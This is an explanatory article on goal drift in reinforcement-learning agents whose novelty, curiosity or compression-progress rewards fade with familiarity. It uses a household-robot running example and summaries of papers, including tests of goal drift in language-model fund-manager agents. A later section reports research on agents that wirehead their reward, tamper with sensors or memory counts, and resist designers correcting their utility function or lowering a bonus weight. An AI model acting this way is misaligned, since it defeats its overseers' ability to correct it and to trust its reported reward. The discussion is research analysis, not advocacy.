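# Goal drift in agents whose rewards fade as they learn

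## What are fading rewards, and what is goal drift?

A fading reward shrinks as an agent becomes familiar with the activity that earns it. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn by trial and error, use such rewards to make their programs explore. For example, a program that earns points for seeing new places earns fewer in each place as the place becomes familiar, so it tends to move on. Goal drift is a change over time in what an agent pursues. Fading rewards seem likely to cause it, since whatever the agent pursues today will usually earn less reward tomorrow. What the agent pursues in the long run depends on what makes the reward fade and on what other rewards it can earn.

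### Agents, policies and rewards

Suppose a household robot's owners give it one point for each dirty cup it brings to the kitchen. The house also has a blank room with white walls, a room with a puzzle box whose levers and catches work in a regular way, and a room where a television shows static.

The robot is called the agent, and the house is called its environment. At each time step, the agent is in some state (where it stands, what it holds, how the levers are set). It takes an action, the state changes, and it receives a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. Training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time.

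"Over time" needs a definition, because a point now and a point next year should perhaps not count the same. The usual one, which Murphy sets out in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), multiplies each reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The sum G is the return. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent does better by reaching the reward sooner. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Murphy also interprets the discount factor as a chance of survival. An agent with γ = 0.99 behaves as if each step had a one per cent chance of being its last, which gives it a horizon of roughly 100 steps. An agent with a much shorter horizon has little reason to cross a long, dull corridor to reach a new room.

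Many learning methods also keep a running estimate of the return the agent can expect from each action in each state. The agent favours the actions with the highest estimates. So the robot chooses each action based on its estimates of future reward, which may be out of date.

### Why engineers reward novelty

At first the robot moves more or less at random, so it is very unlikely to grip a cup, carry it through two doors and set it down in the kitchen. Its reward stays at zero, which gives it nothing to learn from. Engineers call this the problem of sparse rewards. A standard example is the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player moves between rooms and scores only on finding an object, such as a key or torch, or reaching an exit. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) describes such environments as almost impossible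 for agents that explore by adding random variation to their actions.

One remedy is to design rewards for the intermediate steps by hand, but this takes expert knowledge and can be circular. Aubret and colleagues point out that to reward a robot for getting nearer to its destination, the designer has to compute the shortest path, which is the problem the robot was supposed to solve.

The other remedy is an intrinsic reward, such as one for novelty or surprise, which is computed from the agent's own experience or learning. Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) strictly requires that the calculation use only what the agent observes during its lifetime, and no hidden facts about the environment. The points for cups are a task reward (many papers say "extrinsic reward"), supplied from outside for doing the job the designers want done. Aubret and colleagues compare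 two students with the same mathematics homework, one who does it out of interest and one who does it for the grade.

Their definition also requires the task reward to come from a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience. This matters a good deal for long-run behaviour, since the agent gets the same point for the thousandth cup as for the first. A novelty reward does depend on past experience, so two robots can pull the same lever on the same puzzle box and earn different amounts because one of them has pulled it before.

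Engineers often add the intrinsic reward to the task reward. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) gives the common form, in which the total reward at each step is the task reward plus β times the intrinsic reward, where β is a weight the engineer picks. Some researchers let the agent explore on intrinsic reward alone.

Most fading rewards belong to one of three families. A count-based bonus shrinks as the agent revisits a state or repeats an action. No two camera images are exactly alike, so for robots and video games engineers replace the count with an estimate of how familiar an image is. A prediction-error bonus is the size of the error a model makes when predicting what the agent will observe next. A learning-progress reward measures how fast those errors are shrinking, so an error that stays the same size earns nothing. Compression progress, a close relative, is the number of bits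 an agent saves in describing its past experience when its model improves.

In the robot's house the families come apart as follows.

| Room | Count-based bonus | Prediction-error bonus | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | Pays on early visits, then fades | Close to nothing almost at once | Close to nothing almost at once |
| Puzzle | Fades as the robot repeats lever settings | High, then falls as the robot learns the levers | Pays while predictions improve, then stops |
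| Static | Does not fade if every screen counts as new | Stays high | Close to nothing |

The bottom row shows the noisy-TV problem, in which surprise-seeking agents are drawn to randomness they can never learn to predict. Hou and colleagues explain it by separating two kinds of uncertainty. More data will remove the robot's uncertainty about the levers, but not its uncertainty about the next screen of static. A plain prediction-error bonus rewards both.

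Novelty and knowledge can also differ in cases less extreme than static. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett describe a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it makes a permanent choice between inspecting and playing. Inspecting reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves a display switched off. Playing keeps the display running, with digits and colours that follow a random rule the agent already knows, and reveals nothing about the alarm at the outset. Viteri and colleagues prove that under a count-based bonus, every best policy skips the inspection if the scoring period is at least 64 steps. Under a reward for surprise, every best policy skips it at any discount factor between 0 and 1. The count-based bonus does fade in this example, but it fades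 more slowly when the display is running, which is enough to make the agent choose to play.

Not every intrinsic reward fades, either, because "intrinsic" describes where a reward comes from, not whether it fades with familiarity. Empowerment is a reward for having control over what happens next, and a robot with a working light switch can keep collecting it indefinitely. On the alarm machine, it is one bit at every step of the running display, however long the agent has been playing.

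### Three things called goal drift

Suppose the robot spends its first week at the puzzle box and its second week somewhere else. An observer would say that its goal had changed. To explain what might have happened, it helps to distinguish the agent's target, the thing or activity it is working towards at a given time, from its objective, the rule that scores its whole course of experience.

One possibility is that the robot's target has changed but its objective has not. The robot has learned how the levers work, so they now earn it almost nothing, and it has gone to look at the attic. The rule "collect as much novelty as you can" applied in both weeks. The rule can still seem to change during learning, because the same room earns five points on Monday and half a point on Friday. *Improving Intrinsic Exploration by Creating Stationary Objectives* (Creus Castanyer and Romoff, 2023) calls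 count-based bonuses non-stationary for this reason, and notes that they are hard for agents to optimise. The paper's remedy is to add a record of past visits to the state. Being at the puzzle for the second time and being there for the fortieth time then count as different states, each with its own fixed reward, so the rule no longer seems to change.

Another possibility is that the task reward has come to outweigh the bonus. Say that carrying cups earns the robot one point an hour throughout, while the puzzle earns it five points of novelty bonus an hour at the start and a tenth of a point by the end. Once the bonus falls below one point an hour, the robot switches to carrying cups. This too is a change of target under an unchanged objective, but it deserves its own name because engineers usually want it to happen. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*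 (2025) warns that a persistent bonus may bias the trained policy away from the best solution, and recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent understands the local workings of its environment. If an engineer sets a new value of β partway through, however, the objective itself has changed.

The remaining possibility is that the learned policy stops tracking the reward that trained it. The robot chooses its actions using estimates of reward. According to *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* (2020), one weakness of the usual method is that bonuses start high and typically decrease, so the estimates have to keep changing. A bonus the agent once received for reaching a new area persists in the estimates afterwards. The robot may keep returning to the puzzle box because its estimates still include last week's five points. Further experience should eventually correct them, but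 if the engineers stop training before then, the robot will keep visiting a box that no longer earns it anything.

An observer who knows the current rewards can tell these cases apart. If the robot carries cups and doing so now earns more reward than anything else in the house, the balance of rewards has shifted. If it stays at the puzzle while carrying cups would earn ten times as much, its policy is lagging behind the rewards. The cases are harder to tell apart from behaviour alone, because a robot that lingers at an exhausted puzzle looks exactly like one that still has something to learn there.

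### Drift in language-model agents

The phrase "goal drift" has also become common in research on language-model agents, which are programs that use large language models to carry out long jobs from written instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models from 2024 as fund managers in a simulated stock market. Each agent was told to pursue either profit or low carbon emissions, then received emails and news stories that pushed it toward the other goal. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measures how far the share of the budget spent on stocks that fit the assigned goal fell below its level in an undisturbed run. With a plainly worded goal, scores averaged over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to seek profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions. More forceful wording sharply reduced the drift.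 In a harder test, agents first pursued the opposite goal as an interim step. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, showed no drift in its purchases in any of 240 such runs, but when it was under pressure after the longest interim phase, it failed to sell its old holdings (a score of 0.72).

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues repeated the pressure test on newer models, with 10 runs each. The newer models showed almost no drift over 30 steps. But when they took over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, many kept drifting, and only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. Most models recovered in a simulated emergency room, so the effect depends heavily on the setting.

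The cause seems to be different from anything in the robot's house. When Arike and colleagues replaced the interim phase with meaningless filler of the same length, drift mostly fell. When they filled it with examples of the agent giving nonsense replies, drift grew with the number of examples. They regard this as only suggestive evidence that the agents copy whatever pattern of behaviour is already in their context. No reward fades and no training takes place during the run. In an earlier version of the study, *Technical Report* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues also caution that they tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals a model had acquired in training, which is where fading rewards have their effect.

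A language-model agent that drifts in this way gets stuck in what it or its predecessor has been doing. A fading reward causes drift in the opposite direction, because it pushes an agent away from its current behavior, and pushes harder the longer that behavior has gone on.

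## Does the goal change, or only what the agent pursues?

A robot that leaves the puzzle box for the attic has changed its target, but it may not have changed its objective. If it knows the rule that sets its rewards and plans by that rule, its objective is the same. The puzzle's bonus shrank because the robot had played with it before, and the rule specified from the start how much reward a fortieth visit would give. This is the usual argument that the objective hasn't changed, but it doesn't cover the many agents that neither know the rule nor plan by it. Some of those agents would have reason to stop their own interests from fading.

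### A fixed rule over the whole history

A common count-based bonus gives the agent a reward of β/√N on its Nth visit to a state. With β = 8, the agent receives 8 on its first visit to the puzzle, 4 on the fourth and 2 on the sixteenth. The bonus shrinks, but the reward function stays the same if the state includes the visit count.

Viteri and colleagues define their rewards in terms of the history, the full list of actions and observations so far. Their count bonus depends on the history, and so does their reward for surprise, because the agent's forecasts are determined by a fixed starting belief and the history. Bonuses from a trained neural network also fit this definition if the history includes any random choices the learning algorithm made, because the same history then produces the same network and the same bonus.

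Creus Castanyer and Romoff illustrate the point with a reward that differs between odd and even time steps. The reward seems to keep changing to an agent that cannot tell odd steps from even ones, but adding one bit to the state to record which it is makes the reward a fixed function of the state. Visit counts take more space but work just as well, because each step adds one to a single count and leaves the others unchanged. The best policies for the enlarged problem are also best for the original one, because both have the same rewards and dynamics.

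Economists have also argued over whether a change in what someone prefers is a change in their tastes. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) held that tastes are stable and similar from person to person. An article in Mises Daily gives the example of someone who liked chocolate ice cream last year and likes vanilla now. On Stigler and Becker's account, this person has the same tastes as before but a different stock of "consumption capital", built up by past consumption. The article objects that this account rules out changes of taste by definition.

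The objection has some merit. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that every policy is optimal for some reward over histories, such as one that equals 1 when the latest action agrees with the policy and 0 when it does not. So even a robot that wanders from room to room because of a loose wire has a constant objective, if we write one down afterwards. Saying that an agent's objective has stayed the same is informative only if someone could have stated the rule beforehand and the rule is much simpler than the behaviour. A count-based bonus easily meets both conditions. It is a line of code that an engineer wrote before the robot took its first step, and it implies that the reward for the puzzle will keep shrinking.

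An agent with a constant rule could still keep breaking its own plans. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out when this happens. Their setting lets rewards depend on the whole history, as with a diner who prefers pizza to pasta but doesn't enjoy eating either two nights running. They call a way of discounting time-consistent if, in every such environment, the plan that looks best today still looks best when it is time to carry it out. They prove that this holds exactly when the agent's later weights on future rewards are its original weights multiplied by a constant. Discounting by a fixed factor γ per step is therefore time-consistent, and so is weighting all rewards equally up to a fixed final date.

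A planning horizon that moves forward with the agent fails because the agent can keep postponing its reward. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that looks only two steps ahead and can collect a reward of 1/2 now, 2/3 at the next step, 3/4 at the one after, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent with a fixed discount factor γ waits a while and then collects.

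Fading rewards therefore don't by themselves make an agent change its plans. The diner who has pizza tonight can plan on pasta tomorrow and will still want it when tomorrow comes. Similarly, a robot with a fixed γ that plans to spend two days on the puzzle and then a week in the attic will still prefer the attic on day three, as long as it forecast the fading correctly.

### A higher rule that picks the goals

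The constant rule need not mention specific pursuits such as puzzles or attics. For example, *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that chooses its own goals, and with them its own reward functions, under a single higher-level rule.

At the lower level the agent has a goal g, which is a state such as standing in the attic. It receives a reward of 1 in that state and 0 everywhere else. From any state s the goal has a true value V(s), the discounted reward the agent will collect on average if it pursues g with its current policy. The agent does not know V(s), but it learns an estimate of it, V̂(s). After each step it computes a prediction error,

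δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ),

which is positive when things have gone better than the estimate implied.

In the higher-level decision problem, choosing a goal is an action, and the state includes the agent's internal condition. Gershman calls this problem's value function a subjective function because it depends on the agent as well as the world. The goal g is the target, and the subjective function is the objective.

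If the higher level maximised plain value, the agent would pick the nearest achievable goal over and over. Gershman has it maximise expected prediction error, the discounted sum of the errors to come:

U(s₀) = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

Write out the terms and almost everything cancels. The first error contains +γV̂(s₁). The second, once multiplied by γ, contains −γV̂(s₁) and +γ²V̂(s₂), and the third removes the γ²V̂(s₂). This continues down the line, until all that survives is the discounted sum of rewards, whose average is V(s₀), and the very first estimate:

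U(s₀) = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

The step assumes that the estimates are bounded, so that the last leftover term shrinks to zero. It also assumes that the agent keeps V̂ fixed, or nearly fixed, while it adds up the errors, even though it uses those same errors to revise V̂.

Suppose the attic has a true value of 0.8 and the robot estimates 0.2, while the cellar has a true value of 0.5 and the robot estimates 0.1. The attic scores 0.6 and the cellar 0.4, so the robot heads for the attic. As it learns the way, its estimate rises to 0.8 and the attic's score falls to zero. The attic is still just as reachable, but the robot now goes to the cellar. Gershman calls this quenching. An agent that has found its way to the end of a maze gains nothing by staying there or retracing the route, whereas a value-maximiser would do so for as long as the end of the maze kept giving reward.

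While its goal g is fixed, the agent pursues it efficiently, because the subtracted estimate is constant and maximising U is the same as maximising V. Some methods for bounding drift rely on the same cancellation. Gershman compares this efficiency with experiments on children aged four and five. When adults asked them to fetch a pencil from a wall, most took one within easy reach, but children invited to make a game of it tended to jump for the high ones. Jumping was an efficient way to play the game they had chosen, even though it is a poor way to collect pencils.

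Gershman also considers a mixture of the two rules, αV + (1 − α)U, with α between 0 and 1. This equals V − (1 − α)V̂, which becomes αV once the estimates are perfect. With α = 0.1, the mastered attic scores 0.08 and the mastered cellar 0.05. The agent roams while its estimates still contain errors, then prefers whatever has the highest value, so even a small α determines where it ends up.

Whether such an agent's goal changes depends partly on how we describe the agent. Gershman notes that any two-level problem of this kind can be rewritten as an ordinary one-level problem with a larger state, which is the same point as the fixed-rule argument. The two-level version takes less computation because the agent can plan in a much smaller space once it has settled on a goal, though it may also keep a bad goal too long. Gershman thinks the two-level version also better describes some human decisions,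 such as having a baby, which radically changes what a person finds rewarding.

Gershman has not yet turned the theory into a practical algorithm, and leaves open how well it would work with a very large space of goals. It is also unclear how the agent would find V − V̂, since an agent that knew the attic was worth 0.8 would not estimate it at 0.2. The agent needs a second source of information, such as a record of which kinds of goal have turned out better than expected, and its sequence of targets will depend on how good that record is.

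### When the agent misjudges the fading

Suppose a robot has six sessions to fill and does not discount future rewards. A puzzle gives a reward of 8 for the first session the robot spends on it, then 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. Basket-weaving gives 3 every time.

Suppose the robot must pick one activity for all six sessions. If it assumes that the puzzle's reward will stay at 8 per session, it expects a total of 48 from the puzzle and 18 from the craft, so it picks the puzzle. It receives 15.75. From the third session it would prefer to switch, since the four remaining sessions yield a total of 3.75 from the puzzle and 12 from the craft, but it has already committed.

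How much the mistake costs depends on whether the robot can leave and on how fast its estimates catch up.

| Robot | Sessions at the puzzle | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Must pick one activity, ignores fading | 6 | 15.75 |
| Must pick one activity, foresees fading | 0 | 18 |
| Free to leave, moves its estimate halfway to each new payment | 4 | 21 |
| Free to leave, expects whatever the last session paid | 3 | 23 |
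| Free to leave, foresees fading | 2 | 24 |

The robot that moves its estimate halfway each time goes through estimates of 8, 6, 4 and 2.5, so it leaves two sessions late. It loses three points because old bonuses persist, a problem that *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL* describes. An agent that ignores fading can also lose points even when it is free to leave. If opening the puzzle room uses up 7 points, a robot that expects 48 will open it, but even the best use of the room leaves it with 17, one point less than it would have earned by weaving baskets throughout.

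*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) attributes time inconsistency to bad planning, in which the agent mispredicts its own actions. That fits the committed robot. Its rewards followed the same rule throughout, but when it made its plan, it wrongly expected that it would still favour the puzzle in session three.

An agent can learn from experience to correct a forecast like this. *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems* (2024) deals with agents whose preferences about when to stop do shift over time. A naive agent faces the same problem repeatedly, sees that it does not stop when it planned to, and takes this into account in its next plan. Once its plans match what it later does, it is what economists call a sophisticated agent, one that plans around its own later choices. Similarly, a robot that worked on a hundred puzzle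 boxes could learn that its interest in each lasts about two sessions, but a robot with only one box would learn this too late to use it.

Repetition helps only if the robot can tell how far along it is. Creus Castanyer and Romoff point out that standard methods compute the counts during training but do not let the agent observe them. The first visit then looks the same as the fortieth, so a policy without memory has to treat them the same way. In the example, such a policy cannot carry out "two sessions of puzzle, then four of craft". The best it can do is choose at random in every session, picking the puzzle with a probability of about 0.36, which earns about 22.7 on average. An engineer could write down a fixed rule for the rewards, but this learner cannot see the counts that the rule depends on, so the rewards seem to it to change. Showing the agent its counts solves the problem in simple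 cases. When the bonus comes from a neural network, the hidden quantity is the network's weights, which are much harder to give to the agent.

### Would an agent resist losing interest?

Now suppose the robot correctly foresees, at the start of session one, that it will prefer the craft by session three. If it can edit its own code, does it have a reason to prevent that?

Everitt and colleagues study agents that can replace their own utility function, the rule that assigns a reward to each history, at any step. Whether such an agent keeps pursuing its original goal depends on how it evaluates the future. An agent they call "hedonistic" scores each future moment by whatever rule it will have at that moment, so it does best by installing a rule that gives everything the maximum reward. Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility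 to 1, which gives it the maximum without winning. An "ignorant" agent scores the future by its present rule, but plans as if editing itself would not affect what it later does. It is therefore indifferent to editing itself and may damage itself by accident. A "realistic" agent also uses its present rule, but correctly predicts how its edited self would behave. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are optimal by the original rule.

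Rewards for novelty or knowledge can fall under this theorem, because it allows any reward that is a function of the history. Suppose a realistic robot's rule gives it 8 for the first puzzle session, 4 for the second, 2 for the third, and so on. If it lets its interest fade, it collects 24 over six sessions. If it rewrites itself so that its interest never fades, it will spend all six sessions on the puzzle, which is worth only 15.75 under its present rule. The robot therefore has a good reason to refuse the rewrite and no reason to resist losing interest.

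The answer is the opposite if the robot's rule is its current valuation of the puzzle. For example, the rule might be "a puzzle session is worth 8", with learning later changing the 8 to a 4 and then to a 2. By today's rule, six sessions at the puzzle are worth 48. After the changes, the robot will spend two sessions at the puzzle and four at the craft, which are worth 16 + 12 = 28 by today's rule. A realistic agent would therefore give up anything less than 20 points to keep its 8. Everitt and colleagues mention this kind of case as a problem for value learning, because a realistic agent whose utility function changes as it learns will want to turn itself into one that does not learn.

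The two robots differ only in whether the decline is part of the rule or a change to the rule, and they behave identically until they get a chance to edit themselves. An engineer who writes the bonus as β/√N makes the decline part of the written rule. But the trained network may have learned something closer to "puzzles are good", and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

The theorem also relies on two demanding assumptions, that the agent knows exactly what each edit would do and that it discounts in a time-consistent way. Lattimore and Hutter show what happens without time-consistent discounting. One of their agents can take an immediate reward that it values at 8 or wait for a sequence of rewards that it values at 9. By the next step, its weights on future rewards will have changed, and it will abandon that sequence for one that it valued at only 5 at the start. Knowing this, it should take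 the 8 or give up as much as one point of value to bind its later self. Such an agent can have reason to restrain its future choices even if its rewards follow a fixed rule.

The Simpleton Gambit is a cruder temptation. Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced it in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* to test whether agents would modify themselves to their own detriment. The agent can get an enormous reward by making itself unable to do anything but some default action from then on. A maximiser accepts because, as LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* explains, the offer by definition beats every alternative. A pure novelty-seeker would be hard to tempt, because it is rewarded only for new experience, and repeating one default action usually stops providing that quickly.

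Agents can also leave their rule unchanged and tamper with what feeds it. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau imagine a "delusion box" that lets an agent replace what its sensors report. They argue, mostly informally, that an agent whose reward arrives as a number on an input channel will use the box to set that number to its maximum. If the agent would otherwise average half the maximum reward, it will do this by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that seeks correct predictions will feed itself a predictable sequence. The exception is an agent that seeks knowledge, meaning that it tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It has no lasting use for the box, because output that it programmed itself rules nothing out.

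Other fading rewards lack this protection. Under a count-based bonus for camera images, the box could display 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and each image would be new but uninformative. If the program reads the bonus from a stored count, the robot could also erase the count, and the puzzle would give a reward of 8 again even though the rule hasn't changed. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2012) treat an agent's memory as part of the world, so the world can alter it. They conclude that it is hard to guarantee trustworthy memory even with infinite computing power.

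Gershman argues that expected prediction error is hard to game. An agent that found everything rewarding would drive its errors to zero, and one that slowed its own learning to prolong its errors would collect less value. Forgetting looks like a gap in this argument. Since U is V minus V̂, a robot that could lower its estimate for the attic back to 0.2, without forgetting how to get there, would make the attic score 0.6 again.

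Ring and Orseau expect even the knowledge-seeker to guard its code against outside changes, because it must stay intelligent to keep learning. Everitt and colleagues similarly conclude that realistic agents will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified utility function. A robot may accept losing interest in every puzzle it meets, yet still try to stop an engineer from turning down its β.

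## How does compression progress shift an agent's interests?

*Driven by Compression Progress* (Schmidhuber, 2008) proposed rewarding an agent for compression progress, the number of bits it saves when it finds a shorter description of its past experience. The agent gets reward from a subject while it is still finding regularities in it. Once it has found all the regularities it can, it gets more reward by moving to another subject.

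### Bits saved on the same history

The agent keeps its full history of observations, actions and rewards, and a compressor encodes this history in as few bits as it can. The compressor can be a neural network that predicts the next observation, because the agent then needs to store only the observations that the network got wrong. A learning algorithm keeps adjusting the network, and whenever this shortens the encoded history, the agent receives a reward equal to the number of bits saved. A reinforcement learner picks the actions that it expects to bring the most reward of this kind.

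Write pₜ for the compressor at time t, hₜ for the history up to then, and C(p, h) for the number of bits that compressor p needs to encode history h. In its simplest form the reward is

rₜ₊₁ = C(pₜ, hₜ₊₁) − C(pₜ₊₁, hₜ₊₁)

The old and new compressors have to encode the same history. Suppose the household robot's history takes 50,000 bits, and the robot then watches a minute of static that adds 1,000 more. Comparing the old total with the new one would show a loss of 1,000 bits, although the compressor is no worse. When both compressors encode the longer history, the difference is zero.

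If the agent starts with an empty history, its total lifetime reward is the sum of the bits needed to encode each experience when it arrived, minus the bits needed to encode the whole history at the end. A dark room takes almost no bits to encode on arrival, so the agent has almost nothing to save. Static takes many bits on arrival and just as many at the end. Schmidhuber calls both boring for this reason. The agent gets the most reward from experience that takes many bits to encode at first but turns out to have a short description, whether it finds that experience or produces it.

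The dark room and the static may both give the robot a little reward at first. It has to learn that the dark room stays dark, and it can save some bits on static by learning that half the dots are white. But Mittal and Gupta (2026) prove in *Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* that pure noise can give only a finite total reward on a fixed test set, because no model can encode the noise in fewer bits than its randomness requires.

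What counts as noise depends on the compressor. The digits of π look random to a program that predicts each digit from the last few, but a short program can compute all of them. An agent that can discover such programs could find π interesting for a while, whereas a purely statistical agent would treat its digits as noise. Schmidhuber (2007), in *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity*, applies the same idea to a listener choosing a song. A song the listener has just heard ten times is too predictable, and one with a wholly unfamiliar rhythm and tonality seems arbitrary. The listener should pick something in between, which will also become boring in time. People who have studied twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more than people who haven't, on this theory because their training lets them compress it.

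The agent's past also affects what interests it next, because a discovery saves bits on every stored observation it helps explain. Newton's law of gravity shortens the description of all the falling objects an observer has recorded. If the robot has stored 50 sessions with the puzzle box and finds a diagram that saves 10 bits on each, it earns 500 bits at once. A robot that had never touched the box would earn nothing on its old records from the same diagram.

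Schmidhuber also gives a version of C that adds the logarithm of the time the agent needs to reconstruct its history, so halving this time counts the same as saving one bit. Under that measure, the agent can keep getting reward from a subject after finding its shortest description, as long as it keeps finding faster ones.

### A worked example

Suppose the robot can watch three screens. Before it has learned anything, a block of data from any of them takes 1000 bits to encode. The first screen shows an easy pattern, and a block from it takes 600, 400, 300 and 250 bits after one, two, three and four visits. The second shows a hard pattern, and a block from it takes 120 fewer bits after each of the first five visits, then stays at 400. The third shows noise, and a block from it always takes 1000 bits. To keep the sums short, we count the bits saved on a single block from each screen instead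 of on everything in the history.

A greedy robot always goes to the screen where the next visit will save the most.

| Visit | Screen | Bits saved | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Easy | 400 | 400 |
| 2 | Easy | 200 | 600 |
| 3 to 7 | Hard | 120 each | 1200 |
| 8 | Easy | 100 | 1300 |
| 9 | Easy | 50 | 1350 |

The robot leaves the easy pattern before mastering it, because a third visit there would save only 100 bits, while a visit to the hard pattern would save 120. It returns to the easy pattern once it can learn nothing more from the hard one. Its target has then changed twice under the same objective.

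The total of 1350 bits depends only on the patterns' starting and final encoded sizes, since (1000 − 250) + (1000 − 400) = 1350. The sizes in between cancel, as the estimates did in Gershman's sum, so a robot that finished the hard pattern before starting the easy one would collect the same amount. The order still matters when time is short: with only five visits, the greedy robot saves 960 bits, while a robot that makes all five to the hard pattern saves 600.

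The greedy robot also had access to the number of bits each visit would save. A robot that tries every screen once, and then predicts that each will save as many bits as it did on the last visit, needs 11 visits instead of nine to save the 1350 bits. One extra visit goes to the noise and the other to the hard pattern after no more bits can be saved there. Schmidhuber notes that a good learning method has to predict how curiosity rewards will decline, and that traditional methods are not guaranteed to do this well.

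### How practical systems estimate progress

Running two compressors over an entire history takes a lot of computation, and Schmidhuber left less demanding measures to future work. The reward can also arrive late because the compressor may take many steps to improve, and the agent then has to work out which of its earlier actions led to the improvement. Most working systems therefore estimate progress from prediction errors on recent experience.

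Schmidhuber's first design, from 1990, rewarded the agent for its predictor's errors, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor with large errors was about to improve. His 1991 design rewarded the agent for expected changes in the predictor. Static gave this predictor wildly varying targets but hardly changed it in the long run. Another network could learn this and steer the agent away from static.

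A robot that seeks large errors may keep running into a wall, because it cannot predict exactly how it will bounce. Rewarding it for reducing its errors removes that attraction, but *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a further problem for robots that do several different things. If a robot's error is 0.8 when it grips objects and 0.1 when it watches a blank wall, and it compares its latest errors with the ones just before, it will seem to have made great progress whenever it stops gripping and turns to the wall. The switch can bring a larger reward than real improvement at either activity, which makes the robot's behaviour unstable.

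Oudeyer and colleagues' method, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, compares errors only between similar situations. *Category-Based Intrinsic Motivation* explains that the robot stores all its experiences and divides them into regions by similarity. It can then compare today's gripping with last week's. In a region of pure noise, the error curve stays level, so the region yields no reward on average. The researchers put a physical robot on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot moved from easier situations to harder ones and avoided those in which it could learn nothing.

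Hou and colleagues replace the regions with another neural network in a method they call Learning Progress Monitoring. One network predicts the next observation. The other learns from a queue of recent errors how large the predictor's error used to be in a given situation, before its latest update. The reward is

r = (expected log error before the update) − (log error after it)

If the robot's error on the puzzle levers falls from 0.4 to 0.2, it earns a reward of about 0.69. Its error on static doesn't fall after an update, so the reward there averages zero. Hou and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the noise, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain, and that the two reach zero together. They take this to mean that a larger reward indicates more learning. However, the result is only a lower bound on the reward, so the reward could still be large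 when the agent has learned little.

Learning Progress Monitoring did best in the noisier tests. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, agents using it reached 1,434 places when one wall showed random pixels, more than with any other method. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from past observations did slightly better. The pattern was clearer in a task where the agent drives a car in a valley. Learning Progress Monitoring covered 76.5 per cent of the possible states in the clean version, less than four rival methods. When the agent could also trigger random observations, its coverage fell only to 67 per cent, while coverage for one of those four rivals, which rewards errors in predicting what the agent can control, fell from 91 per cent to 13. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the intrinsic reward shrank as exploration stalled, then jumped after about 20 million steps, when the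 agent entered a new area.

*Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (Blad, Längkvist and Loutfi, 2026) keeps no separate record of errors and measures changes inside the predictor, as Schmidhuber's 1991 system did. It uses the gradient, which is the direction in which one training example pushes the network's parameters, and momentum, which is a running average of recent gradients. To compute the reward, the method multiplies each parameter's gradient by its momentum, rescales the result, drops the sign and adds up the values for all parameters. Suppose static pushes one parameter by +1, then −1, then +1 again, while the puzzle levers push another by 0.2 every time. Momentum stays near 0 for the first parameter and settles at 0.2 for the second, so static earns little reward even though its individual pushes are five times as large.

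Blad and colleagues tested the momentum-based reward on an agent that chose which of four groups of images to train on. The groups' labels contained between 0 and 75 per cent irreducible noise. An agent rewarded for prediction error spent far too long on the noisiest group, and its average loss over the whole run was 23 per cent higher than under random choice. The agent with the momentum-based reward divided its time almost evenly, neither favouring nor avoiding the noisy groups, and did about as well as random choice. After mastering the noise-free group, it visited that group slightly less than the others.

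In another test the labels were arbitrary but fixed, so the agent could memorise them. With the momentum-based reward, the agent first chose the groups where its error was falling fastest, much like the greedy robot. With a reward for prediction error, it first chose the groups with the largest errors. The greedy order did not make the agent learn faster overall. A simple error-curve method based on the change in each group's average loss produced the same order, but the agent's choices swung back and forth and it learned more slowly.

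The momentum-based reward helped more in a navigation game called MultiRoom. The agent must find its way through a chain of closed rooms, and it sees only what is in front of it. Whenever it turns, it sees things it could not have predicted, so an agent rewarded for prediction error spends much of its time turning. In the six-room version, that agent did little better than one with no intrinsic reward, while an agent with the momentum-based reward solved the game.

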